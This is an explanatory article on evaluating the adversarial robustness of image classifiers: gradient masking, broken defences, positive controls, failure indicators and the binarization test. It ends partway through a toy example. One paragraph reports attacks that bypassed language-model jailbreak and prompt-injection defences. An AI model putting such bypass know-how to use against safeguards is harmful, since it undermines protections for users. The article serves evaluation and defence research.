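# Deliberately Broken Models as Controls in Adversarial Robustness Evaluation

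## Why a failed attack does not show that a model is robust

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct answers when someone alters its inputs to make it fail. Researchers measure it by attacking the model and counting how often the attack fails. But a poor attack fails on a vulnerable model too. Researchers can check the attack by running it on a control, a model they know to be vulnerable because others have already attacked it successfully or because they deliberately broke it themselves. If the attack also fails on the control, its failure on the model being tested is little evidence of robustness.

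### Adversarial examples and the search for them

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that the model gets it wrong. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual formal definition. Given a natural input $x$, a distance measure $D$ and a small number $\epsilon$, an input $x'$ is an adversarial example if $D(x, x') \leq \epsilon$ and the model misclassifies $x'$. The inputs within distance $\epsilon$ of $x$ make up the ε-ball around $x$.

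A common distance is the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the largest change to any single colour value in the image. With $\epsilon = 8/255$, a usual setting for the small colour photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset, the attacker may shift each colour value by at most 8 of the 255 steps on its scale. Evaluators assume that a shift this small never changes what the picture shows, so if the model's answer changes from right to wrong, they count this as the model's error.

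The limit ε is part of the threat model, which is a description of the attacker's goals, knowledge and permitted changes. A white-box attacker knows the model and all its parameters, while a black-box attacker lacks this knowledge and can typically only send inputs and see the outputs. A defence is a model, or an addition to a model, that its makers claim resists adversarial examples. White-box claims are the strongest, because a model that withstands an attacker with full knowledge also withstands one with less.

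White-box attackers mostly use gradients. They choose a loss function $L(x, y)$, a number that grows as the model's answer moves away from the true label $y$, and compute how $L$ responds to a small change in each pixel. The standard attack of this kind is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Aleksander Mądry and co-workers proposed in 2017 and which *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes as the standard benchmark attack. For the $\ell_\infty$ norm, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, write its update as

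$$x_{i+1} = \mathrm{Proj}_B\big(x_i + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x_i} L(x_i, y))\big)$$

The attack starts at a random point in the ε-ball $B$. The gradient $\nabla_{x_i} L$ gives the direction to move each pixel value to raise the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction, so each value moves by the same step $\alpha$. $\mathrm{Proj}_B$ then clips any value that has left the ball's range back into it. After ten to several thousand steps, the attacker checks whether the model now gives a wrong class.

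### Robust accuracy is an upper bound

Suppose evaluators run PGD on 1,000 test images and the model still classifies 600 of them correctly. They report 60% robust accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that the model gets right under a given attack. The 400 failures are certain because the evaluators can produce a misclassified image for each one. They know only that PGD, with those settings, found no such image for the other 600.

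Write $R$ for the share of images that the model classifies correctly everywhere in the ε-ball, and $R_A$ for the share that survives attack $A$. Every image that counts towards $R$ also counts towards $R_A$, because no attack can find what does not exist. Hence

$$R \leq R_A,$$

with equality only if $A$ breaks every image that can be broken. Adding a second attack, and counting an image as broken when either attack breaks it, can lower the figure but never raise it.

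Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, gave the gap a name. Let $L(\theta)$ be the average worst-case loss of a model with parameters $\theta$, the worst case running over the whole ε-ball, and let $\hat{L}(\theta, f)$ be the average loss at the points that a particular adversary $f$ actually reaches. The model's obscurity to $f$ is

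$$\mathrm{Obscurity}(\theta, f) = L(\theta) - \hat{L}(\theta, f).$$

Papers report the second term, which can err only by making the model look safer than it is. Nobody can compute the obscurity directly either, since that would require $L(\theta)$. But Uesato and colleagues argue that it is much easier to reason about. One asks whether the evaluation would have detected adversarial inputs if the model had any. A control lets researchers test this experimentally.

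An evaluation cannot check every image in the $\epsilon$-ball. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and $\epsilon = 8/255$ allows up to 17 settings for each, so there are up to $17^{3072}$ candidates, a number with nearly 3,800 digits. Random sampling is unlikely to find rare failures. Carlini and colleagues point out that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails one time in a billion. A mathematical proof can give a lower bound on robustness, but in 2019 they judged such proofs often computationally intractable for even modestly sized networks, unless the designers had built the network with the proof in mind.

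An attacker needs only one method that works to break a defence, whereas the defender has to show that no method does, as Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) observe in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) compare the defender to someone who claims to have proved an impossibility theorem. Other mathematicians can reject the proof by finding a flaw in it, without refuting the theorem. By the same reasoning, a critic should be able to reject a robustness claim by showing that the evaluation behind it could not have detected a failure, without first breaking the defence. A badly tested defence may still work, just as a theorem with a flawed proof may still be true.

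A failed attack is still evidence of robustness if the attempt was competent and determined. The slides for Athalye and colleagues' talk give the purpose of an evaluation as "to FAIL to show the defense is WRONG". The strength of the evidence depends on how likely the attack was to succeed if the model was vulnerable, and a robust accuracy figure doesn't measure that likelihood.

### How an attack comes to be weak

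The best-studied reason an attack fails on a model that isn't robust is gradient masking, where the model's gradients are useless to the attack but the adversarial examples still exist. Athalye and colleagues describe three ways a defence's design can cause this. The gradients can be missing or wrong because the defence contains a step that can't be differentiated or arithmetic that is numerically unstable. Random choices inside the defence can scramble the gradients. The gradients can also vanish or explode over a very long computation.

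The arithmetic case is easy to follow in detail. PGD commonly uses the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the model gives to the true class. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give its gradient, which simplifies to

$$\sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,\big(\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y\big),$$

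where the $z_i$ are the logits, the raw class scores that the model converts into probabilities. If the model is extremely confident, $p_y$ is close to 1 and every other $p_i$ close to 0. Every term of the sum then all but vanishes, the computer rounds the gradient to exactly zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Anyone can bring this about by multiplying all the logits by a large constant, which leaves every decision of the classifier, and therefore every adversarial example, where it was. Croce and Hein ran the trick backwards. They took a published CIFAR-10 model whose gradients were zero in almost every coordinate and divided its logits by factors of up to 1,000. The same 100-step PGD attack, ineffective before, now gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness.

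Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, re-ran a set of evaluations that others had already shown to be wrong, using 100 test images per model, and traced each error to its causes. Defensive distillation is an early defence that makes a network's outputs extremely confident. Its robust accuracy fell from 95% to 1% when the attack worked on the logits directly. A second defence, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero, which makes the loss vary erratically with the input. Its robust accuracy fell from 67% to 9% after Pintor and colleagues averaged the loss over many noisy copies of the input, ran more steps and fixed the attack code.

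The other causes lie more in how people run the attack than in the model. Some attacks stop after too few steps. One evaluation used 7 steps of PGD, and another used 10 on an ensemble of networks trained to differ from one another. Pintor and colleagues used 100 steps on that ensemble and reduced its robust accuracy from 48% to zero. Other attacks leave out part of the defence. One defence compresses each image as a JPEG file before classifying it. Its developers could not differentiate through the compression, so they attacked the network without it and then tested the resulting images on the full defence. They measured a robust accuracy of 74%. An attack that approximated the compression step and aimed for confident errors reduced this to about 1%.

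The loss function can also be wrong in a way that more computation can't fix. Tramèr and colleagues found several evaluations that used what they call an inconsistent loss, meaning that an attacker could find its exact maximum and still not have an adversarial example. PGD will still increase such a loss, so the loss curves will look normal even if the attack finds no adversarial examples.

An attack can also fail because of a bug in its code. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in the four most-used Python attack libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks) returned the last point of the search even when that point was not adversarial and an earlier one was. In the original k-winners-take-all evaluation, this bug discarded successful attacks on 23% of the images.

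Carlini and colleagues remark that attacks very often fail only because of a correctable error in how someone applied them. Such errors survive because the people who run the attack usually built the defence and hope the attack will fail, whereas they would quickly investigate an error that made the attack succeed too often.

### The record of broken defences

In 2018 Athalye and colleagues re-examined nine defences from papers accepted that year at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine-learning conferences. The papers claimed white-box robustness for all nine without a mathematical proof. Seven of the defences relied on masked gradients. New attacks broke six of these completely, reducing accuracy to between 0 and 9% when each defence was used alone, and broke the seventh partially, reducing accuracy to 55%. The other two defences used adversarial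 training, which teaches the model to classify adversarial examples generated during training correctly. The better of these two kept 47% accuracy, and the attacks did not contradict the claims made for it.

Adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence under test, can also fail against a model that is not robust. Tramèr and colleagues report that the share of defence papers with an adaptive evaluation rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then chose thirteen defences from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, almost all of which had been tested with adaptive attacks by their own developers, and circumvented every one. Their attacks needed no new techniques and were simpler than those in the original papers. They concluded that the problem was how the earlier evaluations had been carried out, rather than a lack of tools.

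Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they studied, but they chose those defences to illustrate different ideas rather than at random, so the result does not estimate the failure rate for the field. A broader survey by Croce and Hein gives some indication of that rate. They ran a fixed set of four attacks on more than 50 models from 35 papers and found lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported in all but one case. The drop was usually modest, but it exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models.

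The pattern has continued with language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that bypassed 12 recent defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to produce forbidden content) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that a model reads). The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original evaluations had reported success rates near zero for most of the 12.

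Requiring everyone to use one very strong attack may not be enough to test every defence. Croce and Hein propose their set of attacks only as a minimum test for new defences. Tramèr and colleagues hold that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have sufficed against all of the thirteen defences they studied. If they are right, evaluators always have to establish an attack's strength against the specific defence they are testing, and they need a way to measure it.

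### Controls, and four ways to go wrong

Laboratories have long dealt with this problem. To test whether a water sample contains a certain bacterium, a technician spreads some of the water on a plate of nutrient gel and waits. If nothing grows, the water may be clean, but the gel may also be bad or the incubator may have been off. The technician therefore prepares two more plates. The positive control gets a drop of liquid known to contain the bacterium, and something must grow on it. The negative control gets sterile water and must stay empty. An empty sample plate is evidence that the water is clean only if the bacterium grew on the positive control.

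In a robustness evaluation, a positive control is a model known to be vulnerable, on which an adequate attack must succeed. A negative control is a model known to be robust within a stated limit, on which a correct evaluation must not report a successful attack within that limit. The 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues advised trying new attacks on intentionally broken models. The binarization test by Zimmermann and colleagues builds such a model from the defence itself for each test image.

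Controls are experiments too, and they can mislead. That makes four errors to keep apart.

| Error | Where it arises | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Missed vulnerability | Evaluation | Evaluators count a vulnerable model as robust |
| False break | Evaluation | Evaluators report a successful attack where none is valid |
| False pass | Control | A weak attack or faulty evaluation gets through |
| False alarm | Control | An attack that is adequate for the real target fails |

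A false break usually happens because the attack goes outside the threat model. If the makers of a defence claim robustness up to a certain distance, an image beyond that distance does not refute the claim. A false pass often occurs together with a missed vulnerability, but it can also occur without one. For example, a weak attack can pass a control and then fail on a target that happens to be robust, so the verdict on the target is correct only by luck.

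The literature mostly calls these errors false positives and false negatives, but it uses the terms inconsistently. In a figure caption, Zimmermann and colleagues use "false positive" for a flawed evaluation that passes their test, which is a false pass. The same caption counts a flawed evaluation that fails the test as a true positive, so a reader would expect one that passes to be a false negative. Elsewhere in the paper, they set detectors, which are defences that reject suspicious inputs, to a false positive rate of 5%, where a false positive is a harmless image that the detector rejects. The plain names in the table do not depend on which outcome an author calls positive.

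## Models already known to be broken, and other simple checks

In the simplest controls, an evaluator runs the same attack again on a model that everyone agrees is vulnerable, or on the defended model with part of the defence switched off. Carlini (2018), in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, told evaluators to confirm that an attack always succeeds when it may change the image without limit, but he did not suggest attacking broken models. Carlini and colleagues added the advice to attack broken models, along with several related controls, in their 2019 checklist. They warn against following the list mechanically, because its items are "neither necessary nor sufficient" and they expect some completely ineffective defences to pass all of them.

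### Removing the defence, in whole or in part

Most defences add something to an ordinary network. The most basic control is that network without the addition. Ordinary image classifiers have almost no robustness. Pintor and colleagues reduced one to 0% robust accuracy with 100 steps of PGD. An attack that fails on such a model has a basic fault, such as a step size that is far too small or a loss with the wrong sign. Success shows only that the attack works on an undefended network.

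Carlini and colleagues also recommend using the base model as the source of a transfer attack. The attacker finds adversarial examples on the base model, whose gradients are usable, then tests them on the defended model. If many of them still cause errors, the defence is weak, even if it withstood every direct attack. If few do, the result is ambiguous, because the defended model may have other adversarial examples that this search didn't find.

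A finer control removes only the protective parts. Developers who add a protective component often have to make other changes to accommodate it. Carlini and colleagues advise keeping those other changes, removing all the protection and attacking what is left. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to a coarse grid because its protective filter needs such inputs. Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. Without the filter, the model should be easy to break, so if the attack still fails, the rounding is probably blocking it. For any step that can't be differentiated, the checklist also recommends confirming that the attack succeeds on an undefended model that contains the step.

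This control detects obstacles to the attack in the supporting parts of a defence, but not in the protective part, which has been removed. In k-winners-take-all, for example, the unusual activation function is the whole defence, so removing it leaves an ordinary network.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) re-examined a defence that looks at an image in several noisy resolutions, classifies it from several layers of the network and merges the scores with an operation called CrossMax. When they replaced CrossMax with a plain average, their attack worked reliably. This could mean either that CrossMax had supplied the robustness or that it had masked the gradients. They then tried the adversarial examples from the averaged version on the full defence. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 33%, compared with 54%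 when they aimed PGD directly at the full defence, so CrossMax had been masking gradients. After they averaged over the defence's randomness and tuned the attack further, robust accuracy was about 11%, down from 62% under Croce and Hein's standard set of attacks.

Many defences also have a constant, such as the amount of added noise, that their developers believe makes attacks harder as it grows. Setting it too low produces a weakened version that an adequate attack should break. The evaluator can then raise the constant in steps and watch the attack's success rate fall. A falling rate alone doesn't show that the model is becoming more robust, because adversarial examples may only be getting harder to find. For instance, multiplying a model's logits by a large enough constant makes PGD fail without changing any predicted label.

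An attack on a randomised defence can fail because of the randomness or because the attack itself doesn't work. To check, Carlini and colleagues advise fixing the random choices so that the defence becomes deterministic. If the attack still fails, randomness isn't the reason and the attack is probably not working. Once it succeeds, the evaluator gradually restores the randomness, and the success rate should begin to fall. That drop doesn't show whether the noise protects the model or only makes the gradients unreliable. To distinguish the two, attackers average the gradient over many random draws at each step, a technique called expectation over transformation.

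In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) applied this technique to parametric noise injection, a defence that adds random noise inside a network and learns how much to add. Their control was the same network without the noise. They trained both versions adversarially, so the control was already considerably robust. On 100 classes of the ImageNet photograph collection, a ten-step PGD attack with ε = 2/255 left the control at 65.4% robust accuracy and a noisy network at 70.3%. When the attack averaged 25 gradients per step, the noisy network fell to 62.7%, below the control. The same happened with all 16 noisy networks they tested. The control was useful without being broken because it provided the baseline that a defence must beat before its noise can be credited with adding robustness.

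### Borrowed failures and purpose-built ones

Carlini and colleagues note that it is easy to design an attack that will never work on anything. They therefore recommend, mainly to people who have invented a new attack, trying it first on defences that others have already broken or on synthetic models that are insecure by design.

An older broken defence is a more demanding control than an undefended network because it resisted its developers' own attacks. New attacks can also be compared with published results on the same defence. Pintor and colleagues reduced k-winners-take-all to 9% robust accuracy, so a new attack that leaves the same model at 40% under the same perturbation limit is too weak.

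But an attack that is adequate for an old defence can be useless against a new one. Carlini's 2018 page illustrates a similar point with ciphers. One cipher replaces each letter with the letter 13 places further on, and an attacker breaks it by shifting every letter back by 13. That attack fails on a second cipher that shifts by 14, although the second cipher is no more secure.

Pintor and colleagues' measurements show how large this effect can be. They ran Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with two losses. Against defensive distillation, the cross-entropy loss left 99% robust accuracy, while a loss computed from ratios of logit differences left 0%. Against a defence called Turning a Weakness into a Strength, which rejects suspicious inputs, cross-entropy left 3% and the ratio loss left 68%. Someone who had validated the ratio loss on distillation alone and then used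 it on this second defence would have overestimated its robustness by more than 60 percentage points.

Carlini and colleagues say that synthetic models should be insecure by design and that the attack should break them, but they don't explain how to build such models.

### Raising the limit until the attack must succeed

An evaluator can also obtain a positive control without touching the model, by enlarging the attacker's budget until an adversarial example has to exist. Scale the colour values of an image to run from 0 to 1, and let $g$ be the solid grey image in which every value is 0.5. Then for any image $x$,

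$$\|x - g\|_\infty = \max_j |x_j - 0.5| \leq 0.5.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.5$, the attacker can turn every test image into the same grey square. A deterministic classifier gives that square one label, which is correct for at most 10% of a test set with ten equally common classes. Any accuracy above that level means the attack is faulty, because it missed a solution that requires no search. With no limit on the perturbation, the attacker can replace the image with one from another class, so accuracy should drop to zero.

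This control is useful because, unlike the ablated ones, it keeps every component of the defence in place, including any that masks gradients. But it is too easy for an attack to pass. A budget of 0.5 is about 16 times the usual 8/255, and an attack may succeed within that much larger region while missing every adversarial example close to the original image.

Parametric noise injection is an example of a defence that passed. Athalye and colleagues had listed five signs that often accompany masked gradients:

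- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones.
- Unbounded attacks fall short of 100% success.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples.
- A larger limit does not raise the success rate.

According to Popovic and colleagues, researchers commonly treated the absence of all five signs as proof that a defence did not rely on gradient masking, although Athalye and colleagues had cautioned that the list might be incomplete. Parametric noise injection showed none of the five signs, yet its advantage disappeared once the attack averaged gradients.

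Ensemble Everything Everywhere reported even more encouraging results from an unlimited attack. The attack started from a blank image, optimised it towards a class such as "cat" and produced pictures with cat-like features. This suggested that the gradients were informative, at least over large distances. Zhang and colleagues then plotted the loss around a test image and found it full of sharp spikes, which made plain gradient descent unlikely to find adversarial examples. Fixing the randomness made the loss surface much smoother.

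### The control has to contain the obstacle

Testing PGD on an undefended network would not have revealed that PGD fails against k-winners-take-all. PGD reduces an ordinary network's accuracy to 0%, so it would have passed the test, and the 67% robust accuracy it measured for the defence, which is far too high, would have seemed credible. PGD failed because the loss of k-winners-take-all jumps as the image changes, and the undefended network's loss has no such jumps.

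As Zimmermann and colleagues put it, an attack is strong or weak only relative to the defence it is meant to evaluate. A useful control must therefore keep the defence's obstacle to the attack but remove its robustness. Most of the controls above reliably do only one of these. Removing the defence can also remove the obstacle, and an older defence may have a different obstacle. A larger budget does both, but it also makes the attack's task much easier than it will be on the real target.

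For some obstacles, an evaluator can build a suitable control by hand. For example, an evaluator can take an undefended network that PGD breaks easily and multiply its logits by 1,000. The model is as vulnerable as before, but PGD with the cross-entropy loss now fails on most images because the gradient vanishes. An attack that works on the logits directly still succeeds. Such a control would probably have exposed the flaw in the original evaluation of defensive distillation, which failed for the same reason.

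This works only if the evaluator already suspects which obstacle to copy, and with a new defence, often nobody knows. Zimmermann and colleagues avoid guessing by keeping nearly all of the defence, including any obstacles it contains, and planting a weakness in its last layer.

### Monitoring the attack instead

Pintor and colleagues leave the model unchanged and look for symptoms of failure in the attack. Zimmermann and colleagues call such checks passive, in contrast to active tests, which plant an adversarial example and require the attack to find it. Pintor and colleagues sort the known failures of gradient-based attacks into six kinds, each with an indicator and a fix. Two arise from the shape of the loss around the image and four from the way the attack runs.

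| Indicator | When it triggers | Likely failure | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| I1, unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | Part of the model is non-differentiable or numerically unstable | Treat that part as the identity function when computing gradients |
| I2, unstable predictions | The loss varies strongly between almost identical images | Gradients are random or erratic | Average the loss over random draws or noisy copies |
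| I3, silent success | The last point of the search is not adversarial, but an earlier one is | The attack code discards its successes | Return the best point found |
| I4, incomplete optimization | The loss is still improving in the final steps | The attack has too few steps or a poor step size | Adjust either setting |
| I5, transfer failure | The result fools a substitute model but not the full defence | The attack ignores part of the defence | Include every part in the attack |
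| I6, unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even without a distance limit | The search gets stuck in a flat or misleading region | Change the loss |

I6 automates the unlimited-budget control. I5 also corresponds to one of the checklist's controls, because the substitute model is often the defence with an awkward component removed.

Two of the indicators need a threshold. For I2, the evaluator records the loss $L_0$ at the image and the losses $L_1, \dots, L_s$ at $s = 100$ random points within a distance of 0.001, and computes the average relative change, capped at 1:

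$$V(x) = \min\left(\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s}\left|\frac{L_0 - L_i}{L_0}\right|,\ 1\right).$$

The indicator triggers if $V(x)$ is at least 10%. I4 uses the history of the attack, which Pintor and colleagues write as lowering a loss that is small when the model errs. Let $m_i$ be the lowest loss reached by step $i$ of $n$, with $m_0$ the loss at the start. The indicator measures how much of the total improvement came in the last $k = 10$ steps:

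$$D(x) = \frac{m_{n-k} - m_n}{m_0 - m_n}.$$

It triggers if $D(x)$ is at least 1%, meaning that the attack was still making progress when it stopped.

Pintor and colleagues set these thresholds low on purpose, because they consider missing a flawed evaluation far worse than questioning a sound one. The exact threshold for I2 mattered little, because $V$ averaged 0.41 for k-winners-take-all and 1.00 for a defence that randomly transforms its inputs, but stayed below 0.04 for the other seven models used for calibration. They then reported results for the same nine models, so this separation is not an independent test of the threshold.

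*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) objects to checklist tests because they mostly give yes-or-no answers and don't measure how much a model masks its gradients. It proposes graded measures instead. $V$ and $D$ are also graded, although Pintor and colleagues turn each into a yes-or-no answer.

The repair protocol has a fixed order. The evaluator first computes I1 and I2 on a small random sample of images (ten in the experiments) and repairs the gradients if either indicator triggers on even one image. Only after this step does the evaluator run the attack on all images. The evaluator then checks I3, I4 and I5, applies the matching repairs and repeats the attack on the affected images. If none of these triggers and the attack still fails, the evaluator computes I6, again on a small sample. Software can apply some of these repairs, such as returning the best point found. The repairs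 for I5 and I6 need a person who understands the defence, because they involve designing a better loss or substitute model.

### What the indicators found

Pintor and colleagues applied the indicators to 18 models. They considered PGD a sound evaluation for two image classifiers, an undefended one with 0% robust accuracy and an adversarially trained one with 48%, and no indicator triggered for either. For another seven models, all published defences, they reproduced the original evaluations and then repaired them.

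| Defence | Indicators triggered | Original robust accuracy | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | I1, I6 | 95% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | I2, I3, I4, I6 | 67% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | I2, I3, I4 | 32% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | I4, I6 | 48% | 0% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | I4, I5, I6 | 77% | 1% |
| JPEG compression (transfer attack) | I5 | 74% | 1% |
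| Deep neural rejection | I4, I6 | 75% | 3% |

At least one indicator triggered for every flawed evaluation, but Pintor and colleagues had chosen six of the seven because others had already shown them to be wrong. The seventh, of deep neural rejection, is more informative because nobody had broken that defense before. Deep neural rejection adds a rejection class for suspicious inputs. Its developers had attacked it with a version of PGD that left out the sign function, so the steps shrank along with the gradients, and the search stalled or ended up inside the rejection class. Pintor and colleagues ran more steps and changed the loss to keep the search out of that class.

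After the repairs, I4 still triggered on 6% of the images for k-winners-take-all and I6 on two of the ten images sampled, so even 9% may be too high.

Six further models came from recent papers on robust image classification. Pintor and colleagues attacked them with both versions of Auto-PGD and measured robust accuracies between 47% and 90%. I6 triggered for all six. For five of them, the unlimited attack failed on two to five of the ten sampled images, and for the sixth it failed on all ten. Pintor and colleagues call these evaluations unreliable, and an attack that gets stuck with no limit may indeed also get stuck within 8/255. But they did not find a stronger attack for these models, as they had for the seven defences. The warnings could therefore be false alarms, because the attack may be adequate close to the image and fail only farther away.

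The last three models came from outside image recognition. For MalConv, a neural network that detects malicious Windows programs, I1, I3 and I6 all triggered, which suggests that its measured robust accuracy of 26% is too high. No indicator triggered for an Android malware detector or for a network that recognises four spoken words. The Android detector is linear, so its gradient is the same everywhere and the attack can follow it without getting stuck. Its robust accuracy was fairly high, at 58%, when the attacker could add five objects to an app, yet there was no sign that the attack's search had failed. The accuracy fell to 0% when the attacker could add 25 objects.

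### Comparing indicators with broken models

An indicator points to a cause, whereas a failed control shows only that something is wrong. If I3 triggers, for example, the evaluator knows that the code is discarding successful attacks and can fix it within minutes. Indicators also need no second model, so nobody has to argue about whether the control resembles the defence closely enough.

However, indicators can detect only failures that someone has already classified. Pintor and colleagues say that when none triggers, a stronger attack might still lower the result, much as software that passes its tests can still contain bugs. For example, Tramèr and colleagues found inconsistent losses, which an attacker can optimise perfectly without reaching an adversarial example. Such a loss may produce usable gradients, stable predictions and a search that converges, in which case I1 to I4 don't trigger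 and only I6 has a chance of catching the fault. Testing an attack on a broken model requires no theory of what might go wrong, because an adversarial example is known to exist and the tester only has to check whether the attack finds it.

The difference is greatest for attacks that use no gradients. Pintor and colleagues claim their method only for attacks that work by gradient descent. A decision-based attack uses only the label the model returns, so it has no gradient that could vanish and no loss curve to inspect. In principle an evaluator could still compute I3, I5 and I6, which depend only on whether certain images fool the model, but the other three would have no meaning. Zimmermann and colleagues point out that their test works with any type of attack, including decision-based and transfer attacks. Evaluators need this because they often turn to gradient-free attacks when they suspect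 masked gradients, and those attacks can also fail. Carlini and colleagues reported in 2019 that randomised models were the most common kind to defeat them.

Zhang and colleagues used both approaches on the defence Ensemble Everything Everywhere. The original attack passed the binarization test of Zimmermann and colleagues in only 60% of cases, which showed that the attack was too weak but didn't explain why. Plots of the loss surface suggested that the defence's randomness was one cause.

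Neither approach detects an attack that changes images more than the rules allow. The first version of Zhang and colleagues' report used such an attack by mistake. The attack ran in several stages, and each stage measured its changes from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image, so the final images could differ from the originals by up to ten times the permitted limit. An attack with this bug passes positive controls more easily than a correct one, because larger changes help it succeed, and none of the six indicators measures the distance from the original image. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's developers, discovered the bug. For their corrected PGD attack, Zhang and colleagues saved the final images to disk and used a separate program to test them against the original defence and data.

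## How the binarization test plants an adversarial example

Zimmermann and colleagues build a separate control for each test image. They replace only the last layer of the defended classifier, and they train the new layer so that at least one image inside the ε-ball around the clean image gets a different label from the clean image. They then run the original evaluation's attack on the altered classifier. An adversarial example exists by construction, so an attack that finds none has failed. The test score is the share of altered classifiers on which the attack succeeds, and an attack needs at least 0.95 to pass.

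The construction requires a classifier made of a feature extractor and a linear readout. The feature extractor, $f^*$, consists of every layer except the last and turns an image into a list of numbers called features. The readout is the last layer, which multiplies the features by weights and adds constants to produce one logit per class. Standard image networks all have this form, but defences that add a detector or end in another kind of layer need a modified test.

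In 2020, Shan and co-workers proposed planting adversarial examples as a defence. The planted weaknesses would act as honeypots, luring attackers and exposing them, but other researchers later broke the defence. In 2022, Zimmermann and colleagues instead planted adversarial examples to test whether an attack is effective.

### The algorithm

For a clean test image $x_c$, the evaluator takes these steps:

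1. Draw $N_i$ random images that lie closer to $x_c$ than $\xi\epsilon$, where $\xi$ is a number between 0 and 1. These images and $x_c$ itself are the inner points.
2. Draw $N_b$ random images at a distance of exactly $\epsilon$ from $x_c$. These are the boundary points, and each will become a planted adversarial example.
3. Run all of these images through $f^*$ and record their features.
4. Label the inner points 0 and the boundary points 1, and train a linear readout $g$ to tell the two groups apart from their features.
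5. Check that $g$ classifies every one of these points correctly. If it can't, skip this test image.
6. Rescale the weights of $g$ so that its logits cover about the same range as those of the original classifier.
7. Form the altered classifier $h = g \circ f^*$, which computes the features with $f^*$ and then applies $g$. Run the original attack on $h$, starting from $x_c$, and record whether it finds an image within distance $\epsilon$ that $h$ puts in class 1.
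8. Attack $h$ again by guessing images at random inside the ε-ball, and record whether any guess ends up in class 1.

In symbols, the two sets of images are

$$\mathcal{X}_i = \{x_c\} \cup \{\hat{x}_1, \dots, \hat{x}_{N_i}\} \ \text{ with } d(x_c, \hat{x}_j) < \xi\epsilon,$$

$$\mathcal{X}_b = \{\hat{x}'_1, \dots, \hat{x}'_{N_b}\} \ \text{ with } d(x_c, \hat{x}'_j) = \epsilon.$$

The evaluator repeats all eight steps for every test image and trains a new $g$ each time. The test score is the average of the step 7 results over the images. The random attack success rate (R-ASR) is the average of the step 8 results and measures how easy the controls are.

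The task that $h$ performs is artificial. The original classifier distinguishes cats from lorries, whereas $h$ distinguishes mildly perturbed copies of one picture from strongly perturbed ones. A person would see the same cat in all of them. The classifier $h$ has no use beyond this one image, but the attack can still be run on it. As in the original evaluation, the attack receives a classifier, a starting image, a label to change and a limit ε.

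### Why an adversarial example must exist

The guarantee follows directly from step 5. Take any boundary point $x_b$. Since $g$ classifies all the sampled points correctly,

$$h(x_c) = 0, \qquad h(x_b) = 1, \qquad d(x_c, x_b) = \epsilon.$$

So $x_b$ lies within the permitted distance of $x_c$ and gets a different label, which makes it an adversarial example for $h$. This is true regardless of the defence's architecture, how robust the defence is, or which attack is used. If the attack finds no adversarial example, the evaluator can present $x_b$ as one that it missed.

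For an adversarial example to exist, $g$ only needs to put $x_c$ in class 0 and a single boundary point in class 1. Step 5 requires much more than this. It includes the other inner points to make adversarial examples rare. Without them, $g$ could put most of the ε-ball in class 1, and almost any attack would succeed.

A linear readout can separate one planted point from the inner points exactly when the planted point's features lie outside the convex hull of the inner points' features, meaning they are not a weighted average of those features. This condition fails if $f^*$ gives the planted image the same features as the clean one, because then no readout can tell them apart. In practice, the condition rarely fails. Zimmermann and colleagues had to skip only a few images, all for one of the thirteen defences they tested, a randomised method called mixup inference, and they attribute the skips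 to its randomness.

Randomness also weakens the guarantee that an adversarial example exists. If an image's features change each time the classifier runs, $g$ may classify the planted point correctly during training but wrongly on the next run. The adversarial example therefore exists for the random draws that the evaluator used in training, but only probably exists for later ones.

The attack passes step 7 if it finds any image in the ε-ball that $h$ puts in class 1, and there will usually be others besides the planted one. If $f^*$ is continuous, small enough changes to the planted image don't change its label, so nearby images in the ball are also adversarial. Other parts of the ball may contain images with higher class-1 scores than the planted one.

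### A worked illustration in two dimensions

The following toy example uses invented numbers. Suppose an image consists of two values, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the feature extractor returns them unchanged. The clean input is $(0, 0)$ and $\epsilon = 1$ in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, so the ε-ball is the square in which both values lie between −1 and 1. The evaluator plants one boundary point, the corner $(1, 1)$.

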